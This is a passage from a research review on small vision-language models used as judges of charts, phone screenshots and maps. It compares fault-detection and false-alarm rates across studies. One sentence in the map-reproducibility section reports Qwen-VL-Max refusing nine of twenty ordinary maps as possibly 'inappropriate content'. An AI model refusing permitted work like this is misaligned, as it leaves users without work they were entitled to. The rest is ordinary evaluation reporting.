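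Five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters first had to name the type of each diagram. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, with 84.8% accuracy, followed by InternVL2.5, CogVLM2 and Janus-Pro. ChartInstruct, the only one built specifically for charts, got 11.4% right and called most diagrams "scatter-line". Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B went on to the questions about guidelines, so the results below cover only that model.

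The team tried five ways of asking:

- **Individual:** each question in a new conversation, answered directly with yes or no or a number
- **Context:** all the questions in one conversation
- **Elaborate:** a direct answer, then a request to reconsider and explain, then a final answer
- **Summary:** a free answer, which the model then reduces to the required form
- **Introduction:** a description of the relevant parts of the diagram before the questions

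Summary worked best overall. The table compares it with individual questions, with the published figures converted to detection and false alarm rates.

| Problem | Diagrams affected | Individual: found | Individual: false alarms | Summary: found | Summary: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D effect | 35 | 97% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| No label on at least one axis | 283 | 16% | 0.1% | 70% | 5% |
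| No label on the horizontal axis | 234 | 87% | 3% | 95% | 4% |
| No label on the vertical axis | 123 | 79% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Tick marks or tick labels missing | 218 | 10% | 2% | 61% | 31% |
| No legend | 531 | 93% | 0.6% | 95% | 1% |
| Compression artefacts | 270 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

The second and third rows show how much the wording of the question matters. When the team asked whether all the axes had labels, the model found only 16% of the diagrams with a missing label. When they asked about the horizontal axis alone, it found 87%. Letting the model answer freely before giving a verdict helps with the broader question, perhaps because the model then checks the axes one by one. These results favor asking about each element separately when checking several.

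The good results on 3D effects and missing legends are less useful than they look. Of the 35 diagrams with 3D effects, 30 are surface plots, which need three dimensions, and only five are pie charts, where the effect is a fault. A chart without a legend may not need one, for example because it shows a single series. The model can see that there is no legend, but this test doesn't show whether it can tell when one is needed.

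Missing ticks are harder to detect than missing labels. The summary method finds 61% of them but also flags 31% of complete diagrams. Asking about one axis at a time doesn't help as much as it does with labels, and finds only about a quarter of the missing ticks on either axis.

The model missed almost all compression artefacts, the blocks and halos that heavy JPEG compression leaves around sharp edges. It found one case in 270. The commercial GPT-4o found 54% of them, with a false alarm rate of about 18%.

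The model is fairly good at counting. With the summary method, its counts are off by an average of 0.84 for colours and 0.32 for lines. Rückert and colleagues suggest using the line counts to warn about crowded charts. A fixed rule would then set the limit on lines, which is probably safer than asking the model how many are too many.

### Does the trick fool the judge?

In all these tests, the question tells the model what to look for, but most people who ask a model about a chart don't suspect that it's misleading. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether misleading designs change a model's answers to ordinary questions.

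Researchers drew 800 pairs of charts, 100 for each of eight misleading design tricks. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but only one uses the trick. A question might ask how large the difference between two bars is, with seven possible answers in order. Ten models answered, including five open ones with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A trick counted as effective against a model if the model's answers to the honest and misleading charts differed significantly in a statistical test.

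Inverted axes misled all ten models, stretched or squashed charts misled nine, and cut-off axes misled seven. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Phi-4 and LLaVA-v1.6 were each misled by six of the eight distortions, while InternLM-7B and MiniCPM-V2.6 were each misled by three. The models also had to explain their answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a commercial model, pointed out the inverted axis in 79 of 100 cases, while none of the open models did so in any case.

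This method has a weakness. A changed answer is not necessarily a worse one, and a model that gives the same answer to every chart looks immune. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, address the first problem in a rebuilt set of 800 pairs, which adds misleading colours on maps. Their Deception Score is the average of

(error on the misleading chart) − (error on the honest chart),

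where the error is the number of steps between the model's answer and the correct one. If the correct answer is option 3, and a model picks option 4 for the honest chart and option 6 for the misleading one, the pair scores 3 − 1 = 2. A positive average means that the trick makes answers worse.

| Trick | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini-2.5-Pro (commercial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
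| Inverted axis | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 0.18 |
| Chart type unsuited to the data | −0.17 | 0.34 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Cut-off axis | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Bubbles out of proportion | −0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Misleading map colours | −0.15 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Two vertical axes | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 3D pie or ring | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Stretched or squashed chart | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
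| Average | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Average after extracting the chart first | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Inverted axes still mislead the newer small models. On average, they move the models' answers more than two steps further from the truth, enough to turn a slight increase into a slight decrease. Stretching or squashing a chart now has little effect, but the charts and the measure have both changed since 2025, so the models themselves may not have improved.

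Qwen3-VL-2B is probably less robust than its scores suggest. It seems far more robust than the 8B version, which has the highest average of all ten models in the study. The 2B model scores exactly zero on cut-off axes and on double axes, and the study gives no test result for either, presumably because none of its answers changed. A model that ignored the bars and always gave the same answer would also score zero.

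The last row of the table shows a possible remedy. The model first writes a structured description of the chart, including its data and axis settings, and then answers using both the description and the picture. The prompt includes no warning that the chart may be misleading. This method helps the 4B and 8B models but not the 2B. A comparison of two Gemini models shows two ways it can fail. The description may contain wrong values, or the model may correctly note an inverted axis in the description and then ignore it when answering.

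Newer commercial models still have this problem when they act on what they read. For *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of web tasks, taking many of the charts from the 2025 study. An agent might have to use a dashboard to choose which region to prioritise. Replacing the honest chart with a misleading one lowered the average success rate of thirteen models by more than 34 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 80.0% to 37.1%, and in most of its new failures it made the wrong choice that the misleading chart suggested.

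A model that isn't fooled by a misleading chart may still fail to report the flaw. It may read the tick values correctly and give the right answer but never mention that the axis is upside down, which counts as a miss for a judge.

### What the picture cannot settle

A judge can detect a misleading design from the picture only if the picture contains both things it needs to compare. For example, it can compare the bars' heights with their values if the values are printed on them, and it can detect that an axis is inverted or starts at 36% if the ticks are legible.

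Some problems are invisible in a chart without printed values. One Misviz map gives Germany and Denmark different colours although their values are close, while Austria shares Germany's colour despite a larger difference. If a map shows only the colours, nobody can tell which neighbours are nearly equal. Likewise, if a program plots the wrong column of a table or drops some rows without warning, the chart can look normal, and only a comparison with the source will show the error.

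The data table alone is not enough either, because it doesn't record how the program drew the axes. Of the six problems that the Misviz linter covers, only two, uneven bins and items out of order, can be found from the table. Finding the other four requires the axis settings, which must come from the code or the picture.

Spotting other problems requires knowledge of the world. Misviz leaves out charts that show Democrats in red and Republicans in blue, because only someone familiar with American politics would notice the swap. It also leaves out charts that follow every drawing rule but support a false argument, for example by showing only the countries or months that suit the author.

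Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, did include arguments of this kind. They tested 16 models on 2,336 tweets with COVID-19 charts, half of them misleading, without saying what to look for. The smallest model has 12 billion parameters, so none is small in the sense used here. The correlation between the models' verdicts and the correct labels ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors were probably unavoidable, since a model can't detect that a chart leaves out inconvenient countries without their figures.

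## How often do they report faults on screens that have none?

Small models tend to miss faults in charts, but on phone screens they tend to report faults that don't exist. InternVL3.5-8B wrongly flagged 12.3% of the good chart copies in Wu and colleagues' test. When Sun and colleagues showed it fault-free phone screens, it flagged 93% of the real ones and 94% of the computer-generated ones.

### One known fault per screen

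The judge gets a single screenshot, with no reference image or description of the intended design. Its task is to find every element that doesn't match the style of the rest of the page or has a more general problem, such as text running off the screen. It must label the page clean or faulty, draw a box around each faulty element and give a short reason.

Sun and colleagues inject the faults in page code so that they can be certain of the right answers. Their software takes a clean web page that looks like a phone screen, changes one element, redraws the page and reads that element's position from the browser. For example, it may cut the corner radius of one button from 28 pixels to 9 while the cards on the page keep theirs. The software never pastes anything onto the picture, so no seams reveal the fault. It discards any page where the change doesn't show on the first screen.

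The main test has 2,765 screenshots, of which 607 are clean: 120 real phone screens and 487 generated pages. The other 2,158 have one injected fault each.

| Kind of fault | Examples | Screens |
|---|---|---|
| General | Missing image, overlapping elements, faint text, two options selected where only one can be | 920 |
| Local style | One element with a different colour, surface, corner radius or icon from others of its kind | 576 |
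| Foreign component | A tab bar or button taken from another company's design system | 662 |

A design system is a company's set of rules for how its controls look, such as Apple's for iOS 26. A box must overlap the true one by at least half to count as a hit. On a screen with no faults, even one box or a verdict of "faulty" counts as a false alarm.

A second, smaller test covers text layout. It has 367 faults, 75 clean pages and 71 hard negatives, which are clean pages that resemble faulty ones. For example, a faulty page might have one label with wider letter spacing than the labels it should match, while in the hard negative all of them have the wider spacing, so the judge should pass it.

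### Hardly any clean screen passes

The table shows the main results for models used as released. "Style faults found" includes foreign components. The last column shows how many answers the scoring software could not read.

| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
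| Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 89% | 21% | 33% | 2% | 282 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93% | 94% | 13% | 27% | 2% | 182 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B (larger) | 99% | 100% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (larger) | 95% | 99% | 19% | 17% | 3% | 16 |
| GLM-4.6V, 106 billion parameters (larger) | 64% | 25% | 14% | 6% | 5% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (commercial) | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0 |
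| GPT-6.1 Sol (commercial) | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (commercial) | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (commercial) | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna (commercial) | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 1 |

The scoring probably understates the small models' false alarm rates, because it treats an unusable answer as a report of no faults, which counts as correct on a clean screen. Qwen3.5-9B flagged about 533 of the 607 clean screens. If its unusable answers were spread evenly over the test, it gave no readable answer for about 62 of the other 74 and judged only about 12 to be clean. InternVL3.5-8B left about 37 clean screens unflagged, but an even spread would put 40 unusable answers among the 607, so it may not have called any screen clean.

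Qwen3.5-9B draws about eight boxes per screen, and only about one in fifty marks an injected fault. No screen has more than one fault, so with that many boxes precision could not exceed about 10% even if the model found every fault. Poorly drawn boxes are not the main problem, because F1 rose only from 0.04 to 0.05 when Sun and colleagues lowered the overlap required for a match from 0.5 to 0.3.

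The open models that flag fewer clean screens are no more useful. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate apps, flags few clean screens but finds almost none of the faults. Another open model that ran on one GPU flags 23% of the clean real screens and none of the clean generated ones, but it finds only 2% of the general faults and almost no style faults. A third, which needed two GPUs, flags just over a quarter of the clean screens, but 629 of its 2,765 answers were unusable.

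Commercial models do much better, but they still flag between 18% and 62% of the clean real screens. Sun and colleagues set a limit of 15% on these false reports for both real and generated screens. Of the judges that find a meaningful number of faults, only ProofJudge, their specially trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, stays within it.

The comparison is a little unfair to the open models because they had to answer without reasoning first, while the commercial models reasoned at their default or medium settings. In the chart test, MiMo-VL-SFT rejected almost every good copy when its reasoning was turned off. Qwen3.5-9B might also flag fewer clean screens if it could reason, but Sun and colleagues don't report a run with reasoning on. More reasoning did not clearly help the two commercial models they tested at several settings. On a sample of 138 screens, the gains were no larger than the differences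 between two runs at the same setting.

False alarms are a particular problem here because most generated pages have no obvious fault. Two commercial judges checking only for general faults found them on 11% to 14% of 64 generated pages. If 100 pages in a batch of 1,000 were faulty, Qwen3.5-9B would flag about 800 of the 900 clean ones and Gemini 4 Argon about 160. A designer who used Qwen3.5-9B to choose which pages to review would save almost no time.

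False alarms also occur when the judge has a second picture for comparison. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of web screenshots and asked them to list the differences. In 500 pairs, both screenshots came from the same code. GLM-4.6V-Flash, the one small model in the test, reported a difference in 24.2% of these unchanged pairs and named the right change in only 17.1% of the 3,900 pairs that did differ. The larger InternVL3.5-30B-A3B never reported a difference in an unchanged pair, but it found only 4.2% of the real changes. The commercial Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7% of the real changes and reported a difference in 1.6% of the unchanged pairs.

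### Could the judges be right?

One member of the team checked 481 test items by hand and found that 85 (18%) had wrong labels. Some screens labelled clean had faults, and in other items the injected change was hidden or still looked fine. Leaving out these items changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01 and did not change the ranking.

The check offers only limited reassurance because it covered 85 items, 3% of the test. If those items are typical, about 400 more labels are wrong. But errors on this scale can't account for most of the small models' false alarms. If 18% of the screens labelled clean really had a fault, and Qwen3.5-9B was right to flag all of them, it would still have wrongly flagged about 85% of the rest. Under the same assumption, label errors could explain nearly all of Gemini 4 Argon's false alarms.

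A second check suggests that most of Argon's false alarms really are false, though. Three AI judges, including Argon, looked for faults on 75 clean generated pages without seeing the labels. On 13 pages, two of the judges marked the same place as faulty, such as a send button cut off at the edge of the screen. Excluding those pages lowers Argon's false alarm rate on the set from 20% to 16% and leaves about two thirds of its flags unexplained.

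### Colours, corners and icons

Detection varies a lot with the kind of fault. The icon rows cover the 62 icon faults that Sun and colleagues sorted by whether the page itself shows that something is wrong.

| Fault | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 4 Argon (commercial) | GPT-6.1 Sol (commercial) | Claude Opus 5.5 (commercial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different colour | 48% | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Different surface material | 28% | 45% | 54% | 71% |
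| Different corner radius | 45% | 53% | 47% | 66% |
| Foreign component | 32% | 43% | 30% | 48% |
| Wrong icon, visibly out of place | 16% | 26% | 21% | 32% |
| Wrong icon that looks normal | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| General fault | 21% | 38% | 45% | 49% |

The icon results show why Qwen3.5-9B's detection rates mean little, even on colour and corner radius, where it seems to compete with Argon. Three AI judges examined each of the 62 icons and decided by majority that 43 looked normal on their page. One example is a back arrow on a screen where the phone maker would use a chevron. Nothing in the picture shows that such an icon is wrong, yet Qwen3.5-9B boxed 19 of the 43. It boxed only 3 of the 19 icons that were visibly out of place. The simplest explanation is that it boxes many icons whether or not they look wrong, and some of its hits on other faults are probably lucky too.

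Those 43 icons also make the commercial models look worse than they are, since no judge could be expected to find them from the screenshot alone. Argon scored zero on them partly because it was one of the three judges that sorted the icons.

Many of the other faults are subtle. A colour fault typically changes only a thin accent inside a large control, about 2.6% of the pixels in the box. The screens with injected faults measure 720 by 1,600 pixels, which is within Qwen3.5-9B's limit, so image shrinking does not explain the faults it misses.

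Judges still flagged most clean screens when told which design system to check against. In a separate test with 643 screens, where the prompt named the brand and version, Qwen3.5-9B flagged 88% of the clean screens and the commercial models flagged 54% to 89%. Qwen3.5-9B could hardly use the extra information. On 1,316 multiple-choice questions about the brands' design rules, it got 23% right, compared with 19% for guessing.

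### Touching letters and broken words

Sun and colleagues report text layout results for three commercial models and ProofJudge, but not for any small model as released. The commercial models' results still show which faults are hard for much stronger judges.

| Fault or page | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters touch | 17% | 27% | 73% |
| Letter spacing wider than in similar labels | 41% | 59% | 80% |
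| Lines touch | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Lines further apart than in similar paragraphs | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| Short label wraps onto a second line | 43% | 26% | 43% |
| One word or character alone on the last line | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| Word broken in the middle | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Text cut short although there is room | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| **All faults found** | 47% | 54% | 72% |
| **Clean pages flagged** | 32% | 49% | 80% |
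| **Hard negatives flagged** | 56% | 68% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5.5 flags four in five clean pages, though it also finds the most faults overall. The models find almost all broken words and most needless cuts, perhaps because both change the text they read. Touching letters leave the words the same. When the letters were only slightly too close, Argon found 3% of these faults and GPT-6.1 Sol found 9%.

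All three models report faults more often on hard negatives, where every similar label or paragraph has the same wide spacing, than on ordinary clean pages. They seem to react to wide spacing even when it is consistent. Some of these reports may be reasonable, because the widest setting adds almost a third of the font size between letters, and a designer might dislike that on a whole page as much as on one label.

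### Naming a fault and finding it

Small models are better at answering questions about design faults than at finding those faults on a whole screen. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 28 of 31 text-only multiple-choice questions about general design. When Sun and colleagues showed it screenshots with a red box around the defect and asked what was wrong, it chose the right answer in 33 of 70 cases (47%), well above the 17% expected from guessing. On unmarked screens, it found 21% of the general design faults and also reported many faults that weren't there.

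Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered all 31 text questions and 59 of the 70 questions with a red box, but found only 38% of the general faults on unmarked screens. The size of the gap is uncertain because the tests used different pictures and scoring. Still, a user who tests a judge by pointing at a fault and asking what it is will get far too favourable an impression, because the judge doesn't have to find the fault and has no chance to raise a false alarm.

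### Real Android screens

Injected faults might differ from those in real apps, so Sun and colleagues ran the same prompt on 600 real Android screenshots from OwlEye, an earlier project on display faults. Half are normal, and half have problems such as missing images, overlapping text or blur. This test scores only the judge's overall verdict, not the accuracy of its box.

| Judge | Faulty screens caught | Normal screens flagged | Accuracy | Unusable answers |
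|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 97% | 48% | 30 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93% | 93% | 50% | 41 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 3% | 1% | 51% | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (larger) | 52% | 57% | 48% | 207 |
| GLM-4.6V (larger) | 98% | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (commercial) | 96% | 28% | 84% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (commercial) | 99% | 53% | 73% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (commercial) | 100% | 63% | 68% | 0 |

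The small models' detection rates of 93% don't show that they can tell faulty screens from sound ones, because they flagged practically every screen for which they gave a readable answer. Qwen3.5-9B left about 30 of the 600 screens unflagged and gave 30 unusable answers. InternVL3.5-8B left about 42 unflagged and gave 41 unusable answers. Even allowing for rounding, neither model can have judged more than three screens fault-free.

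Other open models show that this isn't inevitable. The most accurate of the nine tested caught 76% of the faulty screens and wrongly flagged 33% of the normal ones.

Faults in real apps can also be much harder to detect than those in OwlEye. In *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), design experts labelled 4,759 pages from Chinese-language apps. Sun and colleagues report that nine general models averaged an F1 of only 22 out of 100 on text overflow in that collection.

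Results on the injected faults predict results on OwlEye moderately well. Across 21 judges and variants, the rank correlation between the two F1 scores is 0.58, where 1 would mean that both scores rank them in the same order. The correlation may be limited partly because a judge can get a fairly high F1 on OwlEye by flagging everything.

The rank correlation between false alarm rates is much higher, at 0.91, but it compares clean real screenshots in the main test with normal real screenshots in OwlEye, so it involves no injected faults. A judge prone to false alarms on one set of real screens will probably be prone to them on another. The rates themselves can still change considerably. GPT-6.1 Sol flags 38% of the clean real screens in the main test and 63% of the normal ones in OwlEye, so a team would need to measure the rate on its own app.

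### When a program acts on the report

A false report can do more harm when a program repairs whatever the judge flags. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and screenshots of 125 pages, 85 with one style fault each and 40 with none. With no hint about where to look, the model fixed 95% of the faults but also changed 12% of the clean pages. When it was given the true location and description of each fault, it still fixed 95% and changed none of the clean pages.

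The program made worse repairs with reports from Gemini 4 Argon than with no reports. It was told to fix only the reported problems that were real and to change nothing else. It fixed 55% of the faults and changed 15% of the clean pages, because a box on the wrong element led it to miss the right one. The trial didn't test any small models as released, but Argon's precision on the main test was 35%, far above the 2% of Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

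## What happens when the image is a map?

No published study seems to give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for a small model inspecting maps. *UniMap-Verify* (2026) addresses a related problem, whether a map agrees with an image of the same place. The few direct tests of VLMs as map inspectors use larger or commercial models. Most of what is known about small models comes from tests of map reading, where they make errors that would mislead an inspector.

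### Comparing a copy with the original

Scientists who repeat a published analysis need to know whether their map matches the original. In *Assessing Map Reproducibility with Visual Question-Answering*, Koukouraki, Degbelo and Kray (2025) tried to automate this check with five models, none of them small. The models first had to tell 20 maps from 20 other charts, then answer eight questions about each map, then compare original maps with altered versions.

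| Model | Maps told from other charts | Questions about one map | Comparing two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 77% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 76% | 73% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 58% | 74% |

In the last two steps, an answer counted only if it settled the question within a limit of 128 to 160 tokens and contained nothing false. Pixtral Large lost most of its points because its answers rambled. Qwen-VL-Max refused nine of the 20 maps as possibly "inappropriate content", so its scores in the first two steps don't measure its performance on those maps.

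The high comparison scores are weak evidence that the models can find faults. Each altered map differed from its original in one respect, such as its orientation, symbols or legend, and the models answered six yes-or-no questions about whether particular aspects were the same. If each change affects only one of the six answers, a judge that always says "the same" would score 83%, about as high as the best models. Some changes may affect two answers, which would lower that figure a little.

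All five models detected that the legend gave centimetres instead of millimetres, but none detected that the data points on one map had moved by several pixels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the positions differed, but cited a change in the colours as the reason. Of the six questions, the one about positions had the lowest average score, at 63%.

Koukouraki and colleagues also built a browser tool around the six questions. It accepts a copy if more than half of the answers are "yes". A map with one serious fault would therefore pass even if the model detected the fault, because the other five answers would still be "yes".

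### Judges inside map-making programs

A VLM can also check drafts of a map while a program is still making it. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that redraws flood and landslide maps for Japanese towns. Several language models select the data, choose colours and symbols, and arrange the legend. GPT-5.5, a commercial model, then scores the map and explains its scores, and the program revises the map until the score is high enough or it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

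Five map experts picked the scoring rubric's eight criteria, such as readable labels and a clear legend, from a list of 16. Because a broad question like "Is the base map clear?" is ambiguous, the rubric splits each criterion into narrower conditions. For the base map, the judge checks whether roads and buildings stay in the background, whether they are distinct from the hazard zones, and whether important structures are still visible beneath those zones.

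After the first round, the judge compares each new draft with the previous one and estimates how much it has improved or worsened on each criterion. The program adds this change to the old score. This makes the scores less erratic, but a misjudgement in an early round carries over into every later score.

Four map experts said that the judge's feedback generally agreed with their own assessments. But the study reports neither an agreement rate nor the number of faults the judge missed, and the experts still found problems in the finished maps. Some symbols were large enough to hide useful information, and the program ordered overlapping hazard layers inconsistently. Either the judge overlooked these problems or the program failed to fix them.

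In a separate trial, 24 people completed map-reading tasks faster with the program's maps than with the official ones, and scored 75% rather than 66%. This is good evidence for the program as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because nobody tried the program without it.

*GeoAgentBench* (2026) also uses a VLM judge, which sees a generated map beside the correct one and scores it from 0 to 100 on the accuracy of its data and its style. In *VisCritic-GIS*, by Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), a model criticises the maps that other models draw as they work through a geographical problem. The conference abstract reports more accurate results but no error rates for the critic. Since five capable models overlooked shifted data points with the original in view, a high score from such a judge is weak evidence that everything is in the right place.

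### The nearest number and the right line

To check a map, a judge must match each number to its line. Contour lines join points of equal height. A closed contour may enclose a hilltop or a hollow, and often only the printed heights show which.

A map might show a long, narrow hill running from west to east, with a point A near its western end. Two contours surround A. The inner one passes 20 pixels west of A, but its label, 900 metres, is at the eastern end of the hill, 130 pixels from A. The outer one passes 50 pixels west of A, and its label, 890 metres, is at that spot.

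A careful reader follows the innermost line around A east to the number 900 and finds 890 on the next line out. The ground rises from 890 to 900 metres towards A, so A is on high ground. A hasty reader assumes that the nearest number, 890, belongs to the innermost line and 900 to the next one out, and concludes that the ground falls towards A, putting it in a hollow.

Both readers read the digits correctly. But a judge that reads like the hasty reader would wrongly flag a correct summit symbol at A and accept an incorrect hollow symbol there.

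*TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested models on 70 pairs of contour plots like this one. Both plots in a pair had the same lines, and each number stayed on its own line. They differed only in whether the number nearest to A belonged to the innermost line or the next one out. The models had to say whether A was higher or lower than its surroundings, so guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how often a model could copy out the innermost line's number when that number was far from A.

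| Model | Correct when the nearest number is on the innermost line | Correct when it is on the next line out | Distant number read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55% | 38% | 86% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 56% | 34% | 94% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 44% | 24% | 76% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 54% | 49% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B (larger) | 73% | 29% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (commercial) | 99% | 59% | |
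| Claude Fable 5.2 (commercial) | 99% | 75% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (commercial) | 96% | 48% | |

Moving the labels significantly lowered accuracy in seven of the ten open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Several models fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, and they tended to follow the nearest number. Missing answers count as wrong, but they explain only part of these low scores. Excluding them raises LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B's accuracy from 24% to about a third. Molmo2-O-7B's accuracy changed little, but it was close to guessing in both versions.

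Misread digits are not the main cause of the drop. When Kawakatsu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only plots whose two numbers a model had copied correctly in both versions, the drop was still significant in seven of the eight models with enough usable answers. The plots are not unreasonably hard for people, since two of the researchers, working without the answers, got 107 of 108 right.

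In another experiment, with maps of real terrain, Qwen3.5-9B judged 75% of the points correctly from the picture alone. When the prompt also gave the two nearest heights, but not which lines they belonged to, it got 62% right. When the prompt gave the height of each of the two lines around the point, it got 97% right. The model can work out whether a point is high or low once it knows which height belongs to which line, but it has trouble matching them itself.

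The same error can affect practical decisions. On 150 pairs of terrain maps with an invented trail, the models had to say whether the trail crossed the contour of a given height. Moving the labels lowered accuracy here too, by 11 to 46 percentage points in seven of the ten open models. Two small models, LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B and Molmo2-O-7B, avoided a significant drop only because they answered "yes" to nearly every question.

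It is less clear how much harm this does on ordinary maps. Kawakatsu and colleagues drew 400 random pieces of Japanese terrain and let Matplotlib place the labels. At 78% of the points inside a labelled ring, the nearest number belonged to a line other than the innermost labelled one. The main test's exact arrangement, with the nearest number on the next labelled line out, occurred at only 5.6%. In a small trial on such maps, only one of the ten open models did significantly worse at points where the nearest number was misleading, but all ten did poorly there, with accuracies between 25% and 62%.

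The researchers tried 11 simple remedies on the models with a significant drop, including enlarging the picture, reminding the model that a number belongs to the line it sits on, and giving worked examples. None removed the drop in any open model. One remedy was a tool that returned the correct height of the innermost labelled line around any point the model chose. Most of the models given this tool rarely used it at the right point, and even when they had the correct height, they did worse when the nearest number was misleading.

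Training Qwen3.5-9B on 20,000 contour plots stopped misleading labels from lowering its accuracy on new contour plots, but not on real terrain maps. On those maps, misleading labels lowered its accuracy by 30 points, compared with 19 before training. The problem also affects scatter plots with a name printed beside each group of points, so anyone using a small model to check labelled charts should expect it.

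### Symbols, legends and scales

A judge also has to interpret the symbols, colours and areas on a map. *CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maps from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. For the first three columns below, the models were given one map element on its own and chose its meaning from five options. For the last column, they were given a whole map and had to determine whether it contained a given feature, such as a restaurant.

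| Model | Symbols | Areas | Lines | Feature present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41% | 17% | 19% | 71% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66% | 22% | 31% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60% | 28% | 31% | 69% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (slightly larger) | 51% | 33% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 82% | 39% | 41% | 84% |
| Random answers | 17% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

Small models recognise many symbols but do little better than chance on areas and lines. Those questions are hard for any model, since a patch of pale green means little without the rest of the map. The last column is the closest to an inspector's task, because a judge looking for a missing symbol must first decide whether it is there. The small models get roughly three in ten of these questions wrong. The published scores don't separate missed features from reports of features that aren't on the map.

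The models also had to list the names of all features of a given type. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found about 62% of the names, and 71% of the names it listed were right. When it had to list several types at once, it still found about 61%, but only 30% of the names it listed were right. The two other small models also gave a much larger share of wrong answers when asked about several types together. Asking a judge about one kind of feature at a time is therefore safer, as with missing axis labels on charts.

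Ung and colleagues examined half of the wrong lists produced by two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The models rarely invented places and mostly misread a name or confused related types of place, such as restaurants and fast-food shops. A judge that makes such errors could report that a symbol is wrong when the map is correct.

Results also depend on how much ground a map covers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identified which two roads met at a coloured marker on 51% of the most detailed maps but only 10% of those zoomed out two levels. *MapReason-OSM* (2026) likewise found that models' answers about street maps can change with the zoom level. Error rates from close-up maps therefore may not hold for a map of a whole district.

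Even strong commercial models have trouble with map legends. *FRIEDA* (Pyo, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about maps in public reports, and many of the questions require combining two maps. People answered 85% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38% correctly. The model's most common mistake, about a quarter of its errors, was matching a colour or symbol with the wrong legend entry. Mistakes with the scale made up another 10% of its errors, and misread or wrongly chosen place names made up 9%.

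The one small model in that test, Ovis2.5-9B, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when it reasoned first and 19% when it didn't. It did best on questions about direction, with 51%, but the marking also accepts the directions on either side of the correct one, so picking one of the eight compass directions at random would score 37.5%. On distances it scored 21%, compared with 78% for people, although any answer within 20% of the true distance counted as correct. Reasoning rarely helped it match symbols with the legend, a task involved in about 5% of the 60 questions it answered correctly only when reasoning.

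Vision-language models seem to find shades of colour especially hard to rank. *MapVerse* (Bhat, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) contains 11,837 questions about 1,025 real maps. On ranking questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75% for maps with markers but only 30% for maps that shade each region by its value. Gemini 2.5 scored 86% and 32%. The questions differ between the two kinds of map, so colour may not explain the whole gap. But a judge that can't rank shades will struggle to notice when a map shows a dry region as wet.

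Accuracy on yes-or-no questions overstates how well the models read maps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72% of these questions correctly, but it got 61% right without seeing the map. All ten models scored between 61% and 63% without it, probably because one answer was more common than the other. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name a place or other item on the map, its accuracy was 27% with the map and 5% without. Anyone choosing a map judge by its accuracy on yes-or-no questions should first check its accuracy with a blank image.

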